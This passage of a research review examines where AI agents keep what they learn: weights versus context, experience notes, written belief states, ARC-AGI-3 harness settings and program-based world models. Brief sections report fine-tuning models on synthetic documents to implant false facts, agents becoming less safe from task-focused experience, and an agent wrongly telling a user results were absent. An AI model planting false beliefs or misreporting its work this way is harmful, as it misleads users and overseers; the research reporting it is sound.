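| Fine-tuning on varied examples | 46% |

Self-distillation kept more answers than repeated statements did, but even the best method lost over half of them. Under the lenient grading, the original model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt and 4% without it. A record in the context is much more reliable than 20 successive updates to the weights, at least for a model of this size.

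In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained models on one fact and then on ten more. Accuracy on the first fact was 44–48% if the later facts came with varied examples and 8–9% if they came as repeated statements. How they had trained the models on the first fact made no clear difference. As in the experiment with capitals, the weights kept some trace of a fact even when the model couldn't answer questions about it. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase that training had produced in the statement's log-probability.

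### Inferences from an implanted fact

A model that has really learned a fact should apply its implications in tasks that never mention it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false facts, including that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents from a world where the fact was true, mixed with ordinary web text. They compared fine-tuning with a persuasive system prompt and with a method that edits the weights directly.

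Three kinds of task required the model to use the fact. For the cake example, the model might write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned and prompted models usually followed the false fact in all three kinds of task, except when it was obviously absurd. The edited models mostly did not. A model can therefore draw far-reaching inferences from a fact in its weights or in its context, so we can't tell from those inferences alone where the fact is.

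When another model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the prompted models often gave up the false fact, while the fine-tuned ones usually kept it and argued back. Telling the fine-tuned models that their training had included something false made little difference. In tests on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning of up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the implanted facts either.

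Models adopted absurd facts less consistently. A model fine-tuned to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems and changed its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars to fit. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, the model correctly identified the law as false.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. These classed most of the implanted facts as true, whether they came from a prompt or from fine-tuning. In a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news events. They caution that a probe might be detecting something odd about the training documents rather than the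 model's disbelief.

They count resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief. But these beliefs were false, and the other model was right to object. An agent that has to revise its model of the world should not hold on to a belief against good evidence. Training notes into the weights may make them last longer but also make mistakes in them harder to correct.

### When the record is gone

An experimenter can separate three outcomes by taking the record away and by supplying a new one.

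| Outcome | Old questions, no record | New facts in a database it can query |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge available only while the record is present | Fails | Succeeds only if somebody retrieves the right record for it |
| A learned habit of looking things up | Fails, though it may still try to query | Succeeds |
| Knowledge that remains in the weights | Succeeds | Succeeds only if it has also learned to look things up |

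One model can show more than one of these. Houliston and colleagues' models had the habit but lacked most of the facts, and a developer could fine-tune the same model on both the habit and the facts.

If an agent's weights are frozen, only the first outcome is possible for what it learns from its notes. Any habit of consulting the notes must come from its earlier training or its instructions. Deleting the notes would not be a fair test if a copy remained in the agent's history, because the agent could read the copy.

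When developers train the notes into the weights, one failed question after the notes are gone does not show that the training had no effect. The copy of Pythia that scored zero on list entries could still complete nearly every statement about the same capitals, so an experimenter has to test for the same fact in several forms.

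## Notes from past attempts: whether agents use what the notes say

In the retrieval experiments, the researchers picked the relevant records, and the models had practised using them during training. An agent that learns from its own past attempts has neither advantage. It may have a useful note in its context and still act as it would have without the note.

Such an agent can keep two kinds of notes. *Raw experience* is the transcript of an earlier attempt, which records what the agent saw and did and how the attempt ended. *Condensed experience* is a short lesson a model has drawn from one or more transcripts. After each attempt, the harness saves the transcript, has a model write lessons from it, or both. When a new task arrives, the harness retrieves notes about similar tasks for the frozen model to read.

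Lessons take up less space than transcripts and should apply to more tasks. In *ReasoningBank* (2026), an agent draws lessons from attempts it has judged to be successes or failures. On web browsing and software engineering tasks, *ReasoningBank* outperformed memory systems that store raw transcripts. But a higher score doesn't show that the agent used the content of the lessons.

### Damaging the notes on purpose

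Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by changing the notes and measuring whether performance changed. They call an agent *faithful* to its experience if its decisions causally depend on that experience. They used four agent frameworks:

- ExpeL collects transcripts and lessons in advance and then leaves them fixed.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its notes after every task.
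- ReasoningBank supplies only lessons, usually three at a time, each a few sentences long.
- G-Memory gives a team of agents a shared store of transcripts and lessons.

The version published at the ICML conference covers 13 models and nine environments, including question answering, mathematics, web browsing and simulated household chores. The table lists the changes.

| Change | Transcripts | Lessons | What it checks |
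|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Delete the whole section | Delete the whole section | Whether the notes contribute anything |
| Empty | Keep the heading, delete the content | Keep the heading, delete the content | Whether the heading alone is enough |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used | Whether the order of events matters |
| Corrupt | Not used | Damage key words or logical links | Whether the advice has to make sense |
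| Irrelevant | Substitute transcripts of unrelated tasks | Substitute general remarks, such as that art expresses emotion | Whether the notes have to fit the task |
| Filler | Not used | Substitute strings of symbols | Whether any text in that position is enough |

Agents usually performed much worse when the transcripts were damaged, but damaging the lessons often made little difference. This happened with GPT-4o in both ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, and with six Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models scored higher overall but were no more sensitive to the content of the lessons.

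The contrast is clearest when G-Memory runs with Qwen3-235B-A22B on 134 household tasks from the ALFWorld simulation. G-Memory starts with reference transcripts that people selected in advance and collects others as it works.

| Notes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.4% |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% |
| The agents' own transcripts emptied | 71.6% |
| Reference transcripts replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |

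With 134 tasks, replacing every lesson with symbols cost the agents a single task, while replacing the reference transcripts cost them 41.

Perhaps agents pay little attention to the lessons because they also have the transcripts. ReasoningBank is a good test of this because it gives the agent lessons without transcripts. Zhao and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate in all four groups. But corrupting them, making them irrelevant, or replacing them with symbols had little effect on the success rate, and sometimes slightly raised it. Two smaller Qwen3 models showed a similar pattern.

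If symbols work about as well as lessons, the benefit can't come mainly from what the agent learned in its earlier attempts. The context still contains a heading that introduces experience from similar tasks, followed by what looks like a list. That may be enough to make the model work more carefully, as an instruction to think step by step might. In that case, the notes would improve the agent's behaviour without adding to what it knows about the website.

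### Other explanations for the missing effect

Some of the changes were milder than they sound. In a published example of corrupted lessons, the advice is to look up an exact name to avoid confusing people with similar names. Error markers replace a few words, but the advice is still readable, so a model that used the lesson could probably still follow it. The irrelevant remarks and the symbols are better tests because they leave no advice to follow.

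The original lessons may also have been too vague to help. A capable model hardly needs a reminder to check a person's exact name. If the advice is already in the weights, deleting it from the context removes no information, so the agent will seem to ignore its notes even if it reads them carefully. O'Neill and colleagues' results on invented facts support this explanation, because even their small model could use a short statement in its context when the question required information from the statement that wasn't in its weights.

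Some tasks don't require experience from past attempts. Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL on two sets of 100 questions that require combining several facts. With its notes intact, Qwen3-32B answered 62 questions correctly in one set and 48 in the other. It answered 63–65 and 43–47 correctly when the transcripts were damaged, and 63–65 and 44–47 when the lessons were damaged. With only 100 questions per set, chance alone could produce these differences. Even damaging the transcripts made no clear difference here, presumably because the model could answer from what it had learned in training.

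Zhao and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of Qwen3 models, using the gradients of the output with respect to the text. The lessons had little influence, the transcripts had more, and the current attempt had the most. They see this as a bias towards nearby text. However, they measured influence just before the agent's final action, and a lesson about how to plan a task could have affected the agent's actions many steps earlier.

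Past attempts mostly compared success rates, which can miss changes in behaviour. If a lesson turns five failures into successes and five successes into failures, the success rate stays the same even though the agent acted differently in ten tasks.

In the published example of an irrelevant transcript, the question asks where somebody's father was born, and the agent looks up two unrelated mathematicians and answers "yes". This transcript demonstrates how to do the task badly, so it could lower the score of an agent given it even if that agent had learned nothing from the original transcripts. Good transcripts also show an agent which commands work and what an answer should look like. An agent can copy these without any model of the environment, so its dependence on transcripts isn't evidence that it has one.

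These results are therefore good evidence that the agents often gained little from the specific content of their lessons, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have used better lessons.

### Using a note badly

An agent can depend heavily on a note and still misuse it. Zhao and colleagues examined WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. For the two Qwen3 models, 61–87% of these failures, depending on the group of tasks, happened because lessons distracted the agent from what the user wanted. In other cases, the agent trusted a lesson about a page's layout over the page itself, or drew a conclusion without checking it.

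In one task, the user wanted the names and prices of Anker phone chargers. The agent with lessons typed the search term and saw unrelated products, apparently because it had never submitted the search. It then followed a lesson about what to do when a search finds nothing, and told the user the results contained no Anker chargers. Without the lessons, the agent pressed Enter and found them. The lesson may have been sensible, but the agent applied it to a situation it had misread.

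Another of the published failures seems to be a grading error. The user asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. With the lessons, the agent reported $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022, which the grader marked as a failure. The grader accepted the agent's answer without the lessons, which was $365.42 for a different order. In another of the study's examples, the $365.42 order is dated May 2023, so it can't have been cancelled in 2022.

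Mistakes like this matter more when an agent learns from its own judgements of its work. *Escaping the Self-Confirmation Trap* (2026) warns that an agent is vulnerable to confirming its own errors if it carries out a task, summarises the result and decides what to remember. Such an agent would store a lesson from the wrong refund as if the refund had been a success. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that even experience gathered only from harmless tasks can make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the experience's focus on getting tasks done.

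### Letting the agent ask for notes

Most harnesses add notes at the start of a task or at every step, whether or not the agent needs them. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), let the agent request notes while reasoning. If it did, the harness retrieved some before the next action. The contents of the store stayed the same.

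Letting the agent request notes gave better results than the fixed schedules in nearly every setting. The researchers then tested two changes: returning nothing when the agent made a request, and supplying notes at random steps instead. They ran these tests with two models, two frameworks and three environments. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ReasoningBank, whose notes are all lessons.

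| | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes when the agent asks | 91.8 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| Nothing when the agent asks | 86.6 | 50.9 | 53.0 |
| Notes at random steps | 84.3 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

Returning nothing lowered the score in all 12 comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.0 points, so notes can help when they arrive at the right moment. In ten of the 12, real notes at random steps led to lower scores than empty replies at the steps the agent had chosen, which suggests that badly timed notes do harm.

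Some of these differences must be due to chance, though. With G-Memory, Qwen3-32B asked for notes only 0.04 times per WebShop task on average, so empty replies can have affected at most about one task in 25 and lowered the score by at most about 4 points. The score fell by 6. The researchers also didn't test replying to requests with symbols or irrelevant lessons, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the notes' content.

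Stronger models seldom requested notes. With ReasoningBank, GPT-5.2 made almost no requests in any of the three environments, while Qwen3-32B made about two per ALFWorld task. GPT-5.2 may already have known what to do, in which case damaging its notes would not test its ability to use them. It may also have failed to notice when it needed help.

### Choosing notes by their effect

A harness usually retrieves notes because they resemble the task, but a misleading note can resemble it just as closely as a useful one. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, instead selects notes by what they do to the answer. For each candidate note *m*, the model answers the question without any notes, with *m*, and with an altered version *m*′. If *s* is the score of an answer, then

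Utility(*m*) = *s*(with *m*) − *s*(no notes)

Stability(*m*) = *s*(with *m*) − *s*(with *m*′)

The harness keeps a note if its utility is above zero and its stability is not negative.

Srivastava tested this with GPT-4.1 on 87 questions about long conversations. Without notes, the model answered only 3% of the questions correctly. The notes included some that were irrelevant and some that were deliberately misleading.

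| How the harness selects notes | Questions answered successfully | Misleading notes selected |
|---|---|---|
| By measured effect | 82% | 0% |
| By similarity to the question | 78% | 61% |
| No notes | 3% | 0% |

Useful notes raised the score by 0.307 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Irrelevant notes lowered it by 0.009 and misleading ones by 0.033. Misleading notes probably lowered the score so little because most answers were already wrong without any notes.

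To calculate the scores in this experiment, the harness needed the correct answer, which a working agent doesn't have. The harness also used labels that marked some notes as harmful, so the measured effects alone don't explain why the misleading notes were kept out. Testing notes one at a time can also miss two notes that help only when used together.

Srivastava's stability formula gives a high value when a slightly altered note is much worse than the original, although the paper describes stability as a check that the note's benefit survives such a change. A note can therefore pass even if any alteration destroys its benefit. A high value is better read as a sign that the model depends on the changed part of the note. For useful notes, the average was only 0.027, so the altered notes kept about nine-tenths of the benefit. Since the model couldn't answer these questions from its weights,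 the alterations must usually have left the important facts intact, a weakness the corrupted lessons shared.

The method is more promising for studying agents than for running them, because an experimenter knows the right answers and can use the same three-way comparison to find out which notes an agent depends on.

### Acting only on written beliefs

An agent that can see its whole history has little need of a summary. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, take the history away. The agent works from a *belief state*, a written summary of what it currently knows about the task. At each step *t*, the model receives two separate prompts:

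1. It writes a new belief state *b*ₜ from the instructions, the previous belief state *b*ₜ₋₁, its last action and the result.
2. It chooses its next action from the instructions and *b*ₜ alone.

Anything the agent has found out during the task is therefore lost if the text of *b*ₜ leaves it out. An example prompt also tells the model not to write about future actions, so that the belief state doesn't turn into a plan. That is a useful precaution, given how readily Mouseli and Moayedi's file-archiving agent followed a plan in its context.

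Lidayan and colleagues first tested DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without extra training. The tasks included Wordle, where the player has six guesses to find a five-letter word, and Mastermind, where the player works out a four-digit code. The models performed worse than agents that could see the full history, by as much as 50% for V3, 58% for R1 and 17% for Gemini, depending on the task.

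The belief states show where the model lost information. Sometimes it left out a clue. It also drew wrong conclusions, such as that a Mastermind code couldn't contain the same digit twice, and "remembered" results it had never received. Each error carried over to the next belief state, whereas an agent with the full history could go back and check. A later result could expose the error, but by then the agent had often wasted too many turns.

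A belief state can also accurately record false information. In one game of Twenty Questions, the answer was "waistcoat". After 15 questions, Gemini's belief state listed as a fact that the garment had short sleeves. Gemini copied the replies to its questions almost word for word, so the error probably came from the model answering them.

Lidayan and colleagues also let agents write belief states with the full history still in context. R1 tended not to use its summary in this condition. In one Wordle game, it had already written that the word had the form S_ART, but it worked this out again from its earlier guesses before choosing the next one. An experimenter who changed the summary might therefore see no effect, even though R1 was using the same information from elsewhere in its context. When R1 had only the belief state, it used 62% fewer tokens to choose actions in tasks where it performed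 about as well as with the full history.

### Training agents to write better beliefs

If poor summaries cause the losses, training a model to write better summaries should reduce those losses. Lidayan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on a Wordle-like game with three-character codes. A program worked out which characters were still possible in each position, and the model received a reward if its belief state matched the program's result. They trained the model on codes made of digits and tested it on codes made of letters, so it couldn't succeed by memorising codes.

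| Training | Average wrong guesses | Longest text in use, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 2,050 |
| Beliefs only, rewarded for the result of the game | 10.8 | 1,050 |
| Beliefs only, also rewarded for correct beliefs | 9.0 | 800 |

When trained with rewards for correct beliefs, the agent did slightly better than the one with the full history and needed less than half as much text. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, matched its full-history counterpart, at 8.3 wrong guesses each. This training gives the weights a better procedure for updating beliefs, but the facts about a particular code are still only in the context.

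Most environments have no program that can work out the correct belief. For a task in which the agent asks a user questions before writing code, Lidayan and colleagues therefore used a more general reward,

log *P*(*o*ₜ | *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ₊₁)

which is higher if the user's latest reply *o*ₜ is easier to reconstruct from the old belief state, the agent's question *a*ₜ and the new belief state *b*ₜ₊₁. The agent's code passed 47.9% of tests with this reward and 45.5% without it, compared with 51.9% for an agent with the full history. The improvement is smaller, perhaps because this reward favours keeping information whether or not the agent will need it.

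The gap between the belief-only and full-history agents is good evidence that the belief-only agents depended on what they had written. But in the code-guessing games, the instructions explained the rules, so the belief states mainly tracked what was possible under those rules. Discovering unknown rules, or noticing that an old rule no longer holds, is a harder test.

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) use one model to write separate claims about the environment and label how certain each one is, on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model chooses actions from those claims, the goal and the latest observation. They trained both models on one kind of text adventure and tested them on three. With Qwen2.5-3B, the system completed 72.8% of tasks, compared with 58.3% for a model trained to act directly from the full history. With Qwen3-4B, the figures were 79.3% and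 74.0%, although the direct model did better on cooking tasks.

The labels became more accurate during an episode. The average error in the stated certainty, measured by the Brier score, fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while the share of claims marked "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%. This is evidence that the system adjusts its certainty as it sees more of the environment. The evidence for a world model would be stronger if the researchers had also changed a claim or its label and found that the next action changed to match.

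## ARC-AGI-3: the same model with and without its earlier reasoning

Lidayan and colleagues gave their agents the rules of the code-guessing games. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, an agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. In 2026, OpenAI and the foundation each ran a frozen model on these games in two ways. The model lost its private reasoning after every move in one setup and kept it in the other, and the scores differed greatly.

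### Games without instructions

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On every turn the agent sees the grid and then presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes its last move. The grid does not change until the agent acts. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and close copies of existing games, so that players could not rely on what they already knew. Every game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes win it, while later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. About ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

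The score for a level depends on the number of actions. If the median person who completed the level took *h* actions and the agent took *a*, the agent scores

(*h* / *a*)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person on a level gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An agent that beats the person can earn a little over 100% for the level, but the score for a whole game is capped at 100%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a seven-level game the last level counts seven times as much as the first.

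Finishing a level would be weak evidence of learning on its own, because an agent can do so by trying everything. The two best entries in a 2025 preview contest worked roughly this way, exploring as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination. ARC-AGI-3 lowers an agent's score for every move made to find something out, but not for reasoning or tool calls. An agent that wins in few actions has therefore either learned a lot from each observation or been lucky. Luck is less likely to last through the later levels, which combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

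The action count still combines exploration and execution, so the score cannot show whether an agent wasted moves because it did not understand the game or because it planned badly.

### A level won on a false theory

The first frontier models to play ARC-AGI-3 did very badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and uses 160 replays to look for the reasons. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

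Most often, a model noticed what an action did but did not work out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action turned a container, and by step 6 it had seen another action pour paint. It never inferred from these that it should turn the container and then dip it to reproduce a target pattern, and it scored zero.

The game ka59 is more instructive because Opus 4.7 seemed to do well at first. It won level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character, but this mistake didn't matter on that level. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 turned its mistaken belief into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

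Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on ka59 as a whole. The game has seven levels, and a player who matches the median person gets 1/28 of the total score, or about 3.6%, for level 1. Opus 4.7 got more than half of that credit for a level it had misunderstood. Counting its actions did not reveal that its theory was false, which became clear only on the next level. People also find ka59 hard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that three of the ten people who tried it finished, and five completed no more than the first level.

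Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, got further and then failed in a similar way. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a series of posts from June, describes how the model won three levels of the game dc22 and then took about 490 actions on the fourth, switching between five theories that contradicted one another.

A model's beliefs are harder to establish than its actions. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official runs, so the foundation used a separate "analysis mode" to have it describe its thinking. The foundation's accounts of Opus 4.7 also conflict. According to the replay analysis, the model recognised by step 4 that objects in the game ar25 move as mirror images, but the June posts describe it as winning the same level by brute force, in 136 actions, without ever stating the rule. The theory in ka59 is easier to accept because the model's failed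 moves on level 2 fit it.

### What the standard harness discarded

Some of these failures may have come from the harness. After each move, the foundation's standard harness carried forward the model's visible reply but not its private reasoning. The prompt told models that their whole reply would be available on the next turn, so a model could leave itself notes there, but the GPT and Gemini models mostly replied with only an action. In June ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite notes more explicitly, but it did not retest the six models it had already scored. GPT-5.5 therefore scored 0.43% while usually leaving itself no explanation of its moves.

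After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI investigated. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model was losing information in two ways. It could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit leaves room for about 42 grids. Opus 4.7 had needed 37 actions for level 1 of the game ka59 alone.

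OpenAI changed both. It kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next, and it replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarises a long history instead of deleting the beginning. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

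OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but it did not tailor the settings to the games. It uses the same settings in its own products and offers them to other developers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind, provided that testers disclose the settings and the cost. OpenAI's claim to have beaten Opus 5 is less well supported, because Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% came from the 55 semi-private games that the foundation uses for official scores, not from the public games.

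A person playing ARC-AGI-3 remembers why they made their last move. In that respect, the runs that kept the model's reasoning are closer to how the foundation tested people.

### GPT-6 Astra under both conditions

In September 2026 the foundation made the comparison itself, using a stronger model and the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carried forward the notes it chose to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserved the model's private reasoning state and compacted long conversations. The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

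| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize publishes single runs, not averages, so the small differences within the adapter column probably mean little, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps between the columns.

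In the standard harness, the score rose steeply from low to maximum effort. We would expect this if the model spent much of its reasoning on working out the game again, since more reasoning per turn would partly make up for the earlier reasoning it had lost. With the adapter, extra effort made almost no difference, but those scores were so close to 100% that they had little room to rise.

In the standard harness, the model did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. The foundation does not explain this, and with one run per setting, the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, one possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

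With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It could not have done this on so many levels if it had held on to false theories for long. Where it solved a game with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

### Notes in an invented shorthand

GPT-6 Astra's visible notes were unusually compact. In the game s5i5, where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers after the verbs stand for colours, and the note lists three changes in the order the model meant to make them. Another, "9−=(39,4)", records where to click to operate a control. In wa30, the model wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

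The foundation had seen similar behaviour in July, when, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it also wrote programs that modelled individual games, an approach related to the one in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

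Some of the notes contain less than ARC Prize's term for them, "compact symbolic world models", suggests. A list of lengths to change is a plan, and an agent can carry out a plan without representing why it works, much as Mouseli and Moayedi's archiving agent followed a plan that no longer fitted the facts. A note of the player's position records the current state but not what any action would do. The entry about the control comes closer to a rule, because it links an action to its effect. To find out whether the model relied on such an entry, ARC Prize would have had to change it and watch the model's next moves, and it reports no such test.

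The model never scored above 62.7% when it had notes but not its earlier reasoning. The standard harness evidently did not carry forward everything useful, even when the model had chosen the notes itself.

### Later models

By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models released in the autumn were still far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%. The list does not give the harness for each score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter.

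A comparison between models can be badly misleading if it doesn't say which harness each one used. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model had played in the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an eightfold increase, but the further rise from 62.7% to 99.9% came from changing the harness.

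### Why the score rose

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each had the same weights in both harnesses, so the improvement must have come from what reached the model's context. Whatever the model learned about s5i5 was in its notes, its preserved reasoning or a summary of its history, and a new run without these has to work out the game again.

It is less clear which of these helped, because both comparisons changed two settings together. OpenAI describes improvements from each setting, but its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games cover only two of the four possible combinations:

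| | Oldest messages dropped | Long history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning discarded | 13.3% | No score given |
| Private reasoning kept | No score given | 38.3% |

If the upper right cell were close to 38%, the main problem would have been the lost history, and if the lower left cell were, it would have been the lost reasoning. The two settings may also interact, because a summary of a conversation that includes the model's reasoning can preserve conclusions that a summary of only moves and grids would leave out.

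With reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. This is weak evidence that the treatment of the history, or of the model's visible replies, matters a good deal. But the foundation does not report what the preserved state contained at that setting, and no one outside OpenAI can read that state.

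Outsiders can't read the state, so the scores are compatible with very different contents. The state might contain the rules of the game, in which case the model was keeping a world model from one turn to the next. It might mostly contain a half-finished plan. Or it might contain only what the model could have worked out again from the moves and grids still in its context, in which case keeping it mainly saved repeated work and gave the model fewer chances to get the answer wrong. The sixfold drop in output tokens fits this last possibility well, but it also fits the first, since an agent that already has the rules has less to think about.

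Three experiments would help to separate these explanations:

1. Run all four combinations of the two settings, several times each, with the same model, games and effort level.
2. Discard the reasoning but keep the complete history, and let the model reason for as long as it needs on every turn. If it then does as well as a model that kept its reasoning, it had lost no information, only the work of interpreting it.
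3. At the start of a new level, replace the preserved reasoning with a correct statement of the rules, with only the model's latest plan, or with an equally long piece of reasoning from a different game.

In the third experiment, a model that needed the rules should do well when given a statement of them and badly when given the plan or the reasoning from another game. The plan would be of little use on a new level. The reasoning from another game would show whether any text of that length helps, as strings of symbols did for some of Zhao and colleagues' agents. The experimenter must be able to read and edit the model's reasoning, so this experiment requires an open-weight model or the cooperation of the company that runs the model.

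The game ka59 would be a good place to try this experiment. An experimenter could let a model win level 1 on the false theory about teleporting, change only that belief in the carried-over text, and see whether the model then pushes the shapes on level 2. In a second group of runs, the experimenter could replace a correct theory with the false one. If the model's moves followed the edited belief in both groups, we would know that it was using a carried-over rule. Continuing the runs would also show how long the model keeps the false rule once level 2 contradicts it.

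## World models written as programs and checked against observations

A program is easier to examine than the private reasoning that GPT-6 Astra carried from one move to the next. If an agent writes its theory of a game as Python code, anyone can read the code, run it and compare its predictions with what happened. The theory is then stored outside the model, whose weights stay frozen.

### From recorded moves to a plan

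Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent around such a program. It used OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that can edit files and run programs, and worked roughly like this:

1. The agent plays some moves, and the harness records each action and the grid that followed.
2. The agent writes functions that build a starting state from the first grid, compute the next state after an action, draw that state as a grid, and recognise a finished level.
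3. A checking program starts from the first recorded grid, feeds in the recorded actions one by one, and compares each predicted grid with the real one, cell by cell.
4. If a cell differs, the agent looks for the rule it got wrong, changes the code, and replays the whole record. A repair therefore has to explain the old observations as well as the new one.
5. A planner searches the program for actions that finish the level. The agent carries them out in the real game, and stops as soon as a real grid differs from the predicted one.

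Simulated moves don't count towards the ARC-AGI-3 score, so the agent can try thousands of them before making a real one. The agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, compared with eight games and 41.29% with GPT-5.4.

The program has to carry its state forward from the first grid because the latest grid may not show everything that matters. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) gives the example of a scrolling level in which the visible part can look identical in two places, although a step to the right reveals something different in each.

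### A rule that fits every record

A program can reproduce everything the agent has seen and still be wrong. Suppose the player pushes a box to the right along a corridor, and in the first two levels the wall happens to be in column 7. The agent could write either of two rules:

- Rule A: the box moves one column unless a wall is in the way.
- Rule B: the box moves one column unless that would put it in column 7.

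| Push to the right | Wall | Rule A predicts | Rule B predicts | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, box in column 5 | Column 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Level 1, box in column 6 | Column 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Level 2, box in column 4 | Column 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 3, box in column 6 | Column 9 | 7 | 6 | Not yet tried |

The two rules come from Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO 3*, who also show why replay can't choose between them. Both rules predict the record *H* with certainty, so the record leaves their relative probability where it was:

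P(*A* | *H*) / P(*B* | *H*) = P(*A*) / P(*B*)

Any preference for rule A has to come from somewhere else, such as what the model learned about walls in training. A preference for simple programs doesn't help, because rule B is just as short.

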